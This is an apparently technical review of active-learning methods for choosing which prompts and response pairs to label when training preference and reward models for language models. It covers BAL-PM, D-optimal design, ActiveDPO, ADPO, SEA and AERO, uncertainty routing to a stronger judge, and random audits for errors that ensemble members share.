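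Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, observed this problem in the Reddit summaries that Gleave and Irving used. The roughly 93,000 comparisons cover about 14,000 posts, so a typical post has six or seven pairs of summaries. When Melo and colleagues selected batches of 320 by mutual information alone, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. Some posts appeared more than ten times in the first batch.

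### BAL-PM

Their remedy, the Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling (BAL-PM), adds a term for the variety of the prompts. Leaving out constants, the score of a prompt and a pair of responses is

$$I(x,y_1,y_2) + \beta\Big[\log D(x) - \frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\Big]$$

$I$ is the mutual information. For the other terms, the method embeds each prompt with a frozen language model and finds its 13 nearest neighbours. $D(x)$ is twice the distance to the 13th, and $n(x)$ is the number of already chosen prompts within that distance. The digamma function $\psi$ grows much like a logarithm. The bracketed expression estimates how much the prompt would add to the entropy of the chosen prompts, so it is high for prompts in sparse, unexplored regions.

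Melo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 and $d$ to 1. The first chosen neighbour therefore lowers a prompt's score by 0.01, and ten neighbours together lower it by 0.029. A reduction of 0.029 would cancel almost all of the 0.03 of mutual information in context 1 of the four-model example, but only a small part of the 0.20 in context 3. The learner updates $n(x)$ after every choice, so it can spread out a batch without waiting for labels or retraining the ensemble.

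The learner chose prompts together with existing pairs of summaries, and received the original human label for each choice. It began with 320 labels and added 320 in each of 75 rounds, for about 24,000. The ensemble consisted of small networks on top of a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters. The experiment measured how well the ensemble predicted human preferences on new comparisons.

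On Reddit posts, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same performance. On news articles, which were not in the pool, it needed 68% fewer. Selecting prompts by mutual information alone was no better than random selection on Reddit posts, which matches Gleave and Irving's result, but it helped on news articles. With larger frozen models of 70 billion and 140 billion parameters, BAL-PM still needed 31% to 33% fewer labels on Reddit posts.

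Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. The members in this experiment also shared a pretrained model, which stayed frozen, yet their disagreement became useful once the learner stopped choosing repeats. Repeated choices therefore probably contributed to Gleave and Irving's earlier failure.

Removing the mutual information term also made the results worse, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain. Replacing the term with the entropy of the average prediction made them worse too. That entropy includes aleatoric uncertainty, which is a serious problem in data where, according to Melo and colleagues, raters typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time.

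The savings may be smaller for a developer who starts without labels. Melo and colleagues used a separate set of 33,083 labelled comparisons to tune the method and decide when to stop training, more than the 24,000 labels in the experiment. They also did not train language models on the resulting rewards. Their evidence that better predictions lead to better policies comes from earlier work and a small simulation in which prompts and responses are single numbers.

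### Classical experimental design

Statisticians faced the same problem long before language models, when they had to plan a set of measurements that would be informative together. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply one of their methods, D-optimal design, to the last layer of a reward model. If $z_i$ is the difference between the two responses' features and $\hat p_i$ is the predicted preference, the method looks for the batch $C$ that maximises

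$$\det \sum_{i\in C} \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top$$

The sum is the information matrix from the theory of linear rewards. Suppose there are two features and every prediction is 50%. Four comparisons with $z = (1,0)$ give a determinant of 0, because they contain no information about the second feature. Two comparisons with $(1,0)$ and two with $(0,1)$ give a determinant of 0.25. The factor $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ gives less weight to comparisons with a predictable winner, falling from 0.25 at a prediction of 50% to 0.05 at 95%.

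Shen and colleagues compared eight scoring rules using three language models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. The rules included choosing comparisons with predictions near 50%, choosing those with the largest predicted differences, and BatchBALD. In each round, they drew 500 prompts at random, formed pairs from ten responses to each, and used the rules to choose from 20,000 candidates. The batches ranged from 125 to 1,000 comparisons.

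D-optimal design and a variant that takes earlier labels into account gave the best and most stable results. Reward models trained on the labels they collected ranked responses to new prompts more accurately and were better at picking the best of 500 responses. Both methods also did better with smaller batches. Retraining took only a few minutes because the reward model was a small network on fixed embeddings.

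Existing reward models, rather than people, supplied both the labels and the standard for judging the results. Learning was also usually more efficient when the labels compared responses to different prompts, but this may not hold with human labelers. A reward model can compare a poem for one user with medical advice for another, but people may not make such comparisons consistently.

The experiment also does not isolate the value of choosing prompts. A selection rule could take several pairs from one of the 500 prompts and none from another, so the choice of prompts and the choice of pairs varied together.

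How well the method avoids redundancy depends on a shortcut. Searching all possible batches is infeasible, so Shen and colleagues score each candidate by how much a change in its weight would affect the determinant for the whole pool. Suppose the pool has 100 pairs with $z = (1,0)$ and four with $(0,1)$, all with predictions of 50%. Relative to the pool's determinant, each common pair scores 0.01 and each rare pair 0.25. A batch of the four highest-scoring candidates would contain only rare pairs, so its determinant would be 0. The paper also gives the alternative of sampling in proportion to the scores, which would usually produce a mixture because the two groups have the same total score.

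### The policy's own uncertainty

DPO trains a policy without a separate reward model, but a developer can still measure the uncertainty of the policy's implied reward. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) measures it with the length from the linear theory, using gradients in place of fixed features. The gradient of a response's implied reward is the rate at which that reward changes with each of the policy's weights. A pair of responses gets a high score if their gradients differ in a direction that earlier comparisons have not covered.

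In each round, the current policy writes new responses to every prompt. The learner then repeatedly selects a prompt along with a pair of its responses, updating the matrix $V$ after each selection without waiting for labels. In the earlier example, 50 prompts had the same feature difference, with a length of 1. Selecting two of them would lower the length for the rest to 0.58. If the pool also contained a prompt whose feature difference had a length of 0.6 and pointed in an unrelated direction, the learner would select that prompt third.

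A full gradient has one entry for every weight in the model, so Lin and colleagues calculate gradients only for a small set of added weights, then compress them by random projection, for example to 8,192 numbers. They also rescale every gradient to the same magnitude, because longer responses tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short responses.

Lin and colleagues report that the method outperformed existing selection methods across several language models and preference datasets. They also argue that different language models need different labels, which a score from an outside model would miss. The mathematical guarantee is for wide, fully connected networks trained with an extra penalty, although they argue that it extends to the architecture of language models. Zhao and Jun's objection to rules based only on width also applies here, since the score can be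 high even when it is clear which response is better.

### Conflicts between a policy and a reward model

Instead of comparing several reward models, a developer could compare a reward model with the policy it is about to train. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, do this by sampling eight responses to each prompt and ranking them twice, by reward and by the policy's probability. If the rankings agree on the order of $C$ pairs and disagree on $D$ pairs, their agreement is

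$$\frac{C-D}{N(N-1)/2}$$

where $N$ is the number of responses. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1.

To compute a second score, the method standardises the rewards and the log probabilities within each prompt to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then takes the absolute difference between them for each response. The method selects a prompt if the agreement between its rankings is below one threshold and its average difference is above another, and it requests labels for all the sampled responses.

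If the rewards and probabilities each follow a normal distribution, their average difference is about 1.13 when they are unrelated and 1.60 when one is the exact reverse of the other. The highest threshold that Liu and colleagues report, 1.6, therefore selects only prompts where the two are close to opposites.

The experiments began with a policy of 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model of 1 billion, trained on largely different data. For the safety task, for example, the two had seen different categories of harm, with one category in common. A stronger reward model or GPT-4o supplied the labels in place of people, with no limit on the budget. The baseline used the same number of randomly chosen prompt and response pairs. The table gives the final policies' scores under the stronger reward model in the runs where it also supplied the labels. Lower scores are better for safety, and higher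 scores for helpfulness.

| Task | Threshold | Random selection | High-conflict selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1.4 | 2.27 | 1.59 |
| Safety | 1.5 | 2.29 | 1.60 |
| Safety | 1.6 | −0.64 | −2.90 |
| Helpfulness | 1.0 | 0.22 | 2.33 |
| Helpfulness | 1.2 | 0.51 | 2.31 |
| Helpfulness | 1.5 | 1.03 | 3.36 |

Without extra labels, the scores were 3.92 for safety and −2.32 for helpfulness. High-conflict selection beat random selection at every threshold, and it also did so when GPT-4o supplied the labels.

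Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement at higher thresholds to better targeting, since a higher threshold selects fewer pairs. But the random baseline, which had the same number of pairs, also did best at the highest threshold on both tasks, and better targeting can't explain that. The gap between the two columns is therefore better evidence for the method than the improvement down each column.

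This conflict differs from disagreement within a consistent set because the policy and the reward model learned from different data, and because a policy's probabilities are not its implied rewards. In the earlier table of three responses, C was the policy's most likely answer but A had the highest implied reward, so the agreement score would be only 0.33 even though the reward came from the policy itself. A long response also tends to have a low probability because every extra word reduces it, so the scores may flag prompts for which the reward model simply favours longer answers.

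The paper argues that conflicts often reveal topics that neither model has learned much about. But the models can also agree on such topics. If both rate a harmful answer highly, the method treats the prompt as needing no human attention.

### Choosing responses but not prompts

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) study the choice of responses separately from the choice of prompts. They use every prompt in a collection once. For each prompt, they obtain one response from each of 30 language models and choose two of the responses for another language model to compare. They then train a language model by DPO and a separate reward model on these comparisons.

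The table shows the improvement over the starting model with the roughly 60,000 prompts in UltraFeedback. The third column averages four benchmarks of maths, instruction following, factual knowledge and general helpfulness. The last column is accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models.

| Rule | Responses it pairs | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | +0.046 | +0.278 |
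| InfoMax | Widest range of predicted preferences | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two that could each be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A likely best and its strongest rival | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | A plausible best and a plausible worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible difference in reward | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | A large and a small Qwen model's answers | +0.137 | +0.100 |

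Pairs chosen by InfoMax, the rule based purely on uncertainty, produced a worse language model than random pairs did. They produced a slightly better reward model, but Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 on that test as insignificant. Their own two methods, double reverse Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, did well on both measures. Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these methods outperformed those trained on 60,000 random pairs.

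Suppose the consistent range for one pair's reward difference is −2 to 2, and for another it is 1 to 5. The first range corresponds to a predicted preference between 12% and 88%, and the second to between 73% and 99%. InfoMax would choose the first pair, where it is unclear which response is better. DeltaUCB would choose the second, although every consistent model prefers the same response. A person's label for the second pair would usually add little information, but the pair gives DPO a clear example of a good response and a bad one.

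DeltaQwen assumes that the larger model's answer is better and uses no labels, yet it had the highest average for language models. Much of the gain in that column therefore comes from choosing good training examples rather than from learning more about preferences. DeltaQwen did badly on the reward model test, which suggests that such examples are a poor substitute for varied comparisons in training an accurate reward model.

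Every rule in the experiment used the same prompts, so the results provide no evidence about which prompts to label. Melikidze and colleagues leave prompt selection for future work. Their results show that changing the pair can have a large effect, so if an experiment changes both the prompt and the pair, the whole gain can't be attributed to the prompt.

### Why the results differ

The experiments varied in how selective they were. Christiano and colleagues kept one candidate in 10, and Gleave and Irving kept one in 16. The smallest batches in Shen and colleagues' experiment took one in 160, and BAL-PM's first batch took about one in 290. A more selective rule can find comparisons with much higher scores, which may help explain the better results. But it also increases redundancy, because near-copies accumulate at the top of a long list. This may be why selecting by mutual information saved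 labels on Reddit posts only with an extra term for variety.

Measures that prevent redundancy can score unusual prompts too highly. Having neighbours ten times as far away raises a prompt's BAL-PM score by 0.023, about as much as the score falls when the learner has already chosen five of its neighbours. This is useful if the prompt covers a neglected topic, but it wastes a label if the prompt is garbled text. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that nonsensical prompts could receive high scores if scattered across the embedding space. Their pool consisted of Reddit posts from an established research dataset, and raw user requests could contain much more nonsense.

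Results also depend on the responses available. When all the responses to a prompt come from one model, they may be too similar for comparing them to be very informative. Melikidze and colleagues used a pool of 30 models of very different sizes, which gave their methods large differences in quality to exploit. In ActiveDPO, the policy writes new responses every round, so the pool changes as the policy improves. A prompt that was worth labelling in the first round may no longer be worth labelling by the fifth, if all eight of its responses are then equally good.

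How hard it is to beat random selection depends on the pool. If half the prompts are near-duplicates, about half the labels go to them under random selection, and any rule that removes duplicates looks good. The developer could get much of that benefit by removing duplicates first and then choosing at random. Das and colleagues made their pool harder for random selection in a different way, by increasing the share of close pairs. Random selection is hard to beat on a clean, narrow collection where most comparisons are about equally useful.

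A fair test of active prompt selection would compare it with random selection on the same cleaned pool, with the same rule for choosing responses within a prompt, so that only the choice of prompts differed. Mehta and colleagues ran this comparison with artificial rewards, and active selection did better. A test on language models would need four groups, one for each combination of random or selected prompts with random or selected response pairs. With 5,000 human labels per group, the experiment would take 20,000 labels, fewer than BAL-PM used in a single run.

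## Experiments that decide prompt by prompt whether to ask

When a developer selects prompts from a pool, the unselected prompts are left out of training. Some methods instead train on every prompt and use an uncertainty score to decide who labels each one. Uncertain prompts go to a person, or to an oracle standing in for one, and the model labels the rest. Mistakes in the score matter more here, because the model may mislabel a prompt that should have gone to a person and then train on that label.

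### APPO's threshold

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, begin with a theoretical algorithm called APPO. It assumes linear rewards and contexts that arrive at random. For each context, APPO goes through these steps:

1. It draws one response uniformly at random as a baseline.
2. It makes an optimistic estimate of every response's lead over the baseline and picks the response with the highest estimate.
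3. If the uncertainty about this pair is at most a threshold $\Gamma$, it gives both responses without asking and leaves its estimates unchanged.
4. Otherwise, it replaces the picked response with a draw from its current policy, asks for a comparison and updates the weights and the policy.

The uncertainty is the length $\|z\|_{V^{-1}}$ from the theory of linear rewards, where $z$ is the difference in features between the two responses. The optimistic estimate is

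$$\hat D = \hat\theta\cdot z + b\,\|z\|_{V^{-1}}$$

with $b$ large enough that the true lead is very likely to be between $\hat D - 2b\|z\|_{V^{-1}}$ and $\hat D$. Suppose the picked response passes the test in step 3. Its true lead is then at least $\hat D - 2b\Gamma$. Its $\hat D$ is also at least as high as that of the truly best response, which is at least that response's true lead. So the picked response is at most $2b\Gamma$ worse than the best one. APPO sets $\Gamma$ so that $2b\Gamma$ is less than $\Delta$, the smallest gap between a best response and any worse one. The picked response must therefore be a best one, and the learner loses nothing by not asking.

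Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total loss is at most $d^2/\Delta$ and the number of questions at most $d^2/\Delta^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. AURORA's bound on questions has an extra factor of $m^3$, which is 8,000 for 20 responses, but AURORA allows non-linear rewards and contexts in any order, and does not require $\Delta$ to be known in advance. AURORA's bound on loss also covers both responses in the pair. Ji and colleagues count only the loss from the picked response, although a user shown both of APPO's responses would always get one chosen at random.

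The constants in the proof are again very large. With 10 features, a gap of 0.5 and reward differences of at most 1, the limit on the number of questions is in the trillions.

### ADPO

The practical version, ADPO, trains a language model by DPO and compares responses by the model's own implied rewards. If the rewards of two responses differ by less than 1.5, which corresponds to a predicted probability between 18% and 82% that the first is preferred, ADPO collects a label. Otherwise it treats the response with the higher reward as preferred and trains on that preference.

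This score measures one model's confidence rather than disagreement among several. It has the weakness that Cohn and colleagues found in their single network, since ADPO never requests a label for a pair when the model is confidently wrong about it. ADPO also keeps requesting labels for pairs on which people are evenly split. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every implied reward difference is zero and ADPO requests a label for every pair. It starts to label pairs itself only as training makes the model more confident.

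Ji and colleagues tested ADPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with about 62,000 prompts. Each prompt had two existing responses and a label that the method could look up. They averaged the model's scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and maths.

| Method | Labels | Average | Truthfulness | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 27.90 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 30.17 |
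| DPO | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 29.72 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.0 | 16,000 | 58.12 | 48.41 | 20.39 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.5 | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 28.51 |

ADPO used about half as many labels as DPO and had a higher average score. But ordinary DPO did almost as well with 35,700 labels as with 62,000, so a developer could have saved nearly as many labels by stopping DPO early. ADPO's advantage came entirely from the truthfulness benchmark. On the other five, it averaged 61.7, against 62.0 for DPO with all the labels.

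With the lower threshold, ADPO labelled about 46,000 pairs itself, and its maths score fell well below the starting model's. The self-assigned labels may have caused some of that drop, although Ji and colleagues suggest overfitting and unstable training as reasons for the weaker scores.

They also tried discarding the confident pairs instead of labelling them. The average was then about 58.5 with 38,000 to 43,000 labels, slightly below DPO's average with 35,700 labels. ADPO's gain therefore seems to come from training on its own labels, and there is little sign that it chose better pairs to ask people about. A version that asked people about random pairs and labelled the rest itself would have tested this directly.

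### SEA's fixed share

In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) use an ensemble instead. Their method, SEA, trains small heads on a frozen language model, keeping each head close to its own starting values. For each prompt, the policy writes several candidate responses. SEA draws one head at random and takes the response that head scores highest. It pairs this with the response for which the heads' predicted preferences vary most.

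Liu and colleagues recommend this pairing when the developer pays people to label. For labels from users of a live product, they recommend pairing the responses that two different heads each score highest, so that both are likely to be good. In their test, choosing the most uncertain pair produced the worst responses during training.

In SEA, the oracle labels a fixed share of the comparisons, and randomly drawn heads label the rest. The heads' labels improved the policy in a test with a 1-billion-parameter model. The oracle's share doesn't depend on whether the heads agree, so SEA uses uncertainty to choose responses but not to decide which prompts the oracle labels.

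### How AERO works

AERO, from Singhal and colleagues, replaces the fixed share with a decision about each prompt. The oracle labels everything in the first eight batches, a total of 1,024 prompts, because the heads start out random and their disagreement means little. After that, each batch of 128 prompts goes through these steps:

1. The current policy writes 20 responses to each prompt.
2. Each of 20 heads votes for its favourite response, and AERO calculates the vote entropy for the prompt.
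3. Otsu's method finds a threshold that splits the batch into high and low scores.
4. Above the threshold, AERO chooses a pair much as SEA does, and the oracle labels it.
5. At or below the threshold, AERO takes the pair for which the heads' average predicted preference is furthest from 50%. The response with the higher predicted preference becomes the winner.
6. The policy trains on both kinds of label by DPO, but the heads train only on the oracle's labels.

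In steps 4 and 5, AERO applies its entropy filter, which removes pairs whose predictions typically fall between 29% and 71%. If no pair is left, it drops the prompt.

The rule in step 6 prevents the ensemble from reinforcing its own predictions. Suppose the heads give response A an average 80% chance of winning, so AERO records A as the winner. Training the heads on that label would push their predictions above 80% without any new evidence. The heads would agree more, and similar prompts would be less likely to reach the oracle. Keeping these labels out of the heads' training data blocks this direct feedback, but indirect feedback remains because the policy learns from the labels and then writes the responses that the heads evaluate next.

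SEA uses a single randomly chosen head to assign each label because averaging could hide the heads' uncertainty. When Singhal and colleagues tried this in AERO, it did slightly worse than averaging the heads for most of training. The heads had already agreed on the prompts they labeled, so there was less uncertainty for averaging to hide.

### Otsu's threshold on six scores

Otsu's method comes from image processing, where it separates dark pixels from light ones. It sorts the scores, tries every split and picks the one that maximises

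$$w_0\,w_1\,(u_0-u_1)^2$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of scores in the lower and upper groups and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the groups' averages. The squared difference favours groups that are far apart, and the product of the shares favours groups of similar size.

Suppose six prompts have vote entropies of 0, 0, 0.20, 0.42, 0.80 and 1.00. With 20 heads, 0.20 means one head disagreed with the rest, and 0.42 means three did, all choosing the same alternative.

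| Prompts in the lower group | Average below | Average above | Value to maximise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.113 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.123 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.071 |

The best split puts four prompts in the lower group, so the oracle labels only the last two, whereas it would have labeled four prompts under binary disagreement.

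The threshold depends on the scores in the batch. If the six scores were 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.20 and 0.42, the best split would again put four in the lower group, and both prompts with dissenting votes would go to the oracle. AERO therefore sends a prompt with three dissenters to the oracle in one batch and labels the same prompt itself in another. Multiplying every score by 0.01 would not change the split, so AERO keeps sending prompts to the oracle even when the ensemble is nearly unanimous about every prompt in the batch.

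AERO sent between 19% and 66% of each batch to the oracle. The share averaged 46% for general instructions and 32% in a test on summaries, where the heads agreed more often.

### AERO's results

Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with SEA and with online DPO, which samples two responses to every prompt and has the oracle compare them. The main external test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. The table gives final length-corrected win rates, with the number of oracle labels in brackets.

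| Starting model | Before training | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1% | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.71% | 40.47% (38,400) | 44.36% (27,300) | 44.39% (18,300) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.1% | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |

For the two small models, AERO's and SEA's figures are averages over three training seeds. On Qwen, AERO was better than SEA by about one percentage point with 30% fewer labels. On the smallest Llama model, the difference is well within the margin of error, and Singhal and colleagues do not claim a winner. The 8-billion-parameter results come from a single seed and are practically tied, but AERO used a third fewer labels.

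The methods scored about the same on a second external benchmark, Arena-Hard, for the 8-billion-parameter model. After a correction for style, AERO won 17.2% of comparisons, online DPO 17.7% and the untrained starting model 17.0%. AERO's main advantage is therefore that it needs fewer labels for about the same quality.

AERO uses fewer oracle labels than online DPO but more computing time. Across three runs on the smallest Llama model, AERO used about 160 GPU-hours and online DPO about 67, mostly because AERO generates ten times as many responses. AERO therefore saved about 1,200 oracle labels per extra GPU-hour, which is an excellent trade if people supply the labels but a less obvious one if the oracle is a small reward model.

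### Random routing at the same rate

A method that labels many prompts itself will use fewer oracle labels however it chooses them, so the most important test of AERO's score is a comparison with a version that chose prompts at random. That version sent the same average share of prompts to the oracle and used the same responses, filter and rules for choosing pairs. Across three seeds on the smallest Llama model, AERO had a higher average win rate at every label budget and did better overall in each of the three paired runs. If the choice of prompts made no difference, AERO would do better in all three runs by chance one time in eight.

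This is more direct evidence for choosing prompts by disagreement than most experiments on pools provide, because the rules for choosing pairs stayed the same. AERO may still do better either because the oracle's labels are more informative on contested prompts, or because AERO would make more mistakes if it labelled those prompts itself. Random routing changes both at once, but a developer could separate them by discarding the prompts that the oracle doesn't label, under both AERO and random routing.

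The adaptive threshold matters less than the ranking of prompts by vote entropy. A version that always sent the top 46% to the oracle did about as well as AERO. Singhal and colleagues varied this share in a single-seed test. The win rates below are against the starting model, with the oracle as judge.

| Share sent to the oracle | Oracle labels | Final win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10,400 | 66.2% |
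| 25% | 16,700 | 65.6% |
| Otsu (about 46%) | 26,900–27,600 | 63.8–64.6% |
| 65% | 39,800 | 66.8% |

The version that sent only 15% to the oracle did at least as well as AERO with well under half the labels. Otsu's method looks for a gap in the scores without accounting for what a label costs or how much it would improve the policy, so we have no reason to expect it to find the cheapest threshold. It does save the developer from tuning a share for each model and dataset. Singhal and colleagues note that the lower shares still need testing with more seeds and an independent judge.

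All labels in these experiments came from the oracle, a fixed reward model with 8 billion parameters that always gives the same answer to the same comparison. The oracle also judged the win rates in the random-routing test and in the table above, so a policy that learned to exploit its mistakes would have scored well. Removing the filter for ambiguous pairs made only a small difference because the oracle's answers were consistent, but the filter could matter more with human raters.

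### Asking a stronger model

A developer can also send uncertain comparisons to a slower, more accurate AI judge. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used about 6,800 preference pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model that reads two responses together and predicts which is better. The judge was DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before giving its answer.

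Their score comes from one model. The network turns each comparison into a list of 4,096 features $\phi$, and a final linear layer turns these into a reward difference. After training, one more pass through the data builds a matrix $H$ that is almost the same as the information matrix for linear rewards. The uncertainty of a new comparison is

$$u = \sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^\top H^{-1}\phi}$$

with $\lambda$ set to 10. It is close to 1 for comparisons like those in the training data and rises for unfamiliar ones. The model also divides its predicted reward difference by $u$. A difference of 2 with $u = 1.4$ becomes 1.43, which lowers the predicted preference from 88% to 81% but doesn't change the winner.

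The score is still related to disagreement, even though it is computed without an ensemble. The term $\phi^\top H^{-1}\phi$ is the squared length from the linear theory, and it approximates the variance of the reward difference across all the final layers that fit the data. It doesn't account for networks that would have learned different features. Like APO's score, it doesn't depend on which response those final layers prefer.

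Less certain predictions were less accurate on two benchmarks. Xu and colleagues report only p-values for this relationship, below $10^{-29}$ for 2,985 comparisons and below $10^{-136}$ for 11,943. The p-values are this small mainly because there were so many comparisons. If the test treated each comparison as a separate data point, both correspond to a rank correlation of only about −0.2.

A weak correlation can still be useful for choosing which comparisons to send to the judge. The table gives accuracy when the judge decided the most uncertain comparisons and when it decided the same number chosen at random.

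| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Most uncertain | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Without the judge, accuracy was 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench. When the judge decided every comparison, accuracy was 92.3% and 88.1%. Sending the judge 42.5% of RewardBench comparisons, chosen by uncertainty, gave about 86% of the improvement from sending it all of them.

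The judge took longer on uncertain comparisons, so equal numbers of calls did not take the same time. But on RewardBench, choosing comparisons by uncertainty still beat choosing them at random when the total time was about equal. Sending the judge the most uncertain 24.1% of comparisons took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while sending it a random 42.5% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%.

The benefit was smaller when Xu and colleagues used these judgements to train a language model. When about 18% of comparisons went to the judge, the trained model won 29.8% of Arena-Hard comparisons with uncertainty routing and 28.5% with random routing, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. Uncertainty routing was ahead at all three thresholds on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, so a small but real gain is plausible.

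The experiment used the judge's verdicts to train the policy but not the preference model, so the preference model would be just as uncertain about the same comparison next time. The experiment therefore measures the value of correcting a prediction when it is needed, but not how much a label improves the model's predictions on other prompts, which is usually the reason to pay for one. Xu and colleagues suggest that future work could retrain the preference model on the judge's verdicts and send the most uncertain comparisons to people.

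### Errors on which the ensemble agrees

Routing by disagreement relies on the ensemble being right when its members agree. Singhal and colleagues checked this in a separate run by asking the oracle about every pair that AERO had labelled on its own. The labels matched in 4,876 of 6,381 cases (76.4%), even though AERO labels only prompts with low disagreement and picks the pair about which the ensemble is most confident.

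If these errors were random, they would mostly slow training down, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones by about three to one. Errors that the heads share are more dangerous, and some are likely because all 20 heads use the same encoder and learn from the same labels. Suppose the heads all overrate answers in list format, as the ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment did. They would agree, so AERO would record the list as the winner and train the policy to write more lists. AURORA wouldn't request a label for such a prompt either, but it wouldn't train on a wrong one.

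The error can then become harder to find, because once the policy writes mostly lists, all 20 responses to a prompt may be lists. The heads might still disagree about which list is best, and the prompt would then go to the oracle, but the oracle's answer would not show whether a paragraph would have been better.

AERO has some protection against shared errors, since the heads keep learning from the oracle. If a contested prompt pairs a list with a better paragraph, the label can correct the heads' judgement on other prompts too. But such pairs are not guaranteed to appear. Asking the oracle whenever the ensemble's confidence is low does not solve the problem either, because the heads can be confident in an error they share. Singhal and colleagues tried a rule of this kind, and it used about 38,000 labels and gave slightly worse results.

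Shared errors may also affect some users more than others. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias in AI labels as any departure from people's preference probabilities. A model trained on pooled labels could depart furthest from the preferences of small groups. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies a setting with several personas where people label selected comparisons, an AI labels the rest, and both sets of labels train the policy. It evaluates the allocation of comparisons by how well the training labels serve the different personas, which would reveal a poorly served group even if the average looked good.

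### Random audits

A developer can look for errors that the reward models share by having a person label a small random sample of the prompts on which the models agree. In each run on the smallest Llama model, AERO labelled about 33,000 prompts itself and sent about 27,300 to the oracle. Auditing 5% of the self-labelled prompts would take about 1,700 more labels, an increase of 6%. This is less than a tenth of the labels that AERO saved compared with SEA.

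With 1,700 audits, the developer could estimate an error rate near 24% to within about 2 percentage points. About 30 batches would yield 100 audits, so the developer could start estimating the rate before the end of the run. If the error rate were too high, the developer could lower the threshold so that more prompts went to people.

The audit labels could also train the heads, which otherwise get no labels from prompts on which they agree. At a 5% audit rate, each audited prompt represents 20 such prompts, so the developer could give its label 20 times the usual weight. Training would then represent these prompts fairly, but a mistaken audit label would also count 20 times.

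Audits are much less useful for rare problems. If the ensemble is always wrong about a type of prompt that makes up 1% of the prompts its models agree on, about 17 audits will fall on that type, enough to reveal the problem if someone sorts the results by type. If the type makes up one in 10,000 of those prompts, the chance that any audit will fall on it is only about 16%. A developer who worries about a rare and dangerous type has to audit it at a higher rate, and so has to know in advance what to look for.

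Auditing only the pair that AERO labelled would also miss a policy that writes only lists, so some audits should compare a current response with one from another source, such as the model before preference training.

Human audits would be noisier than the check with a fixed oracle. If a typical rater agrees with the majority 85% of the time, an ensemble that always predicted the majority's choice would appear to be wrong in 15% of audits. To measure that rate, the developer needs several raters to label some of the audited prompts. With three raters on 300 of the 1,700 prompts and one on the rest, the audit would take 2,300 labels, adding about 8% to AERO's original budget.
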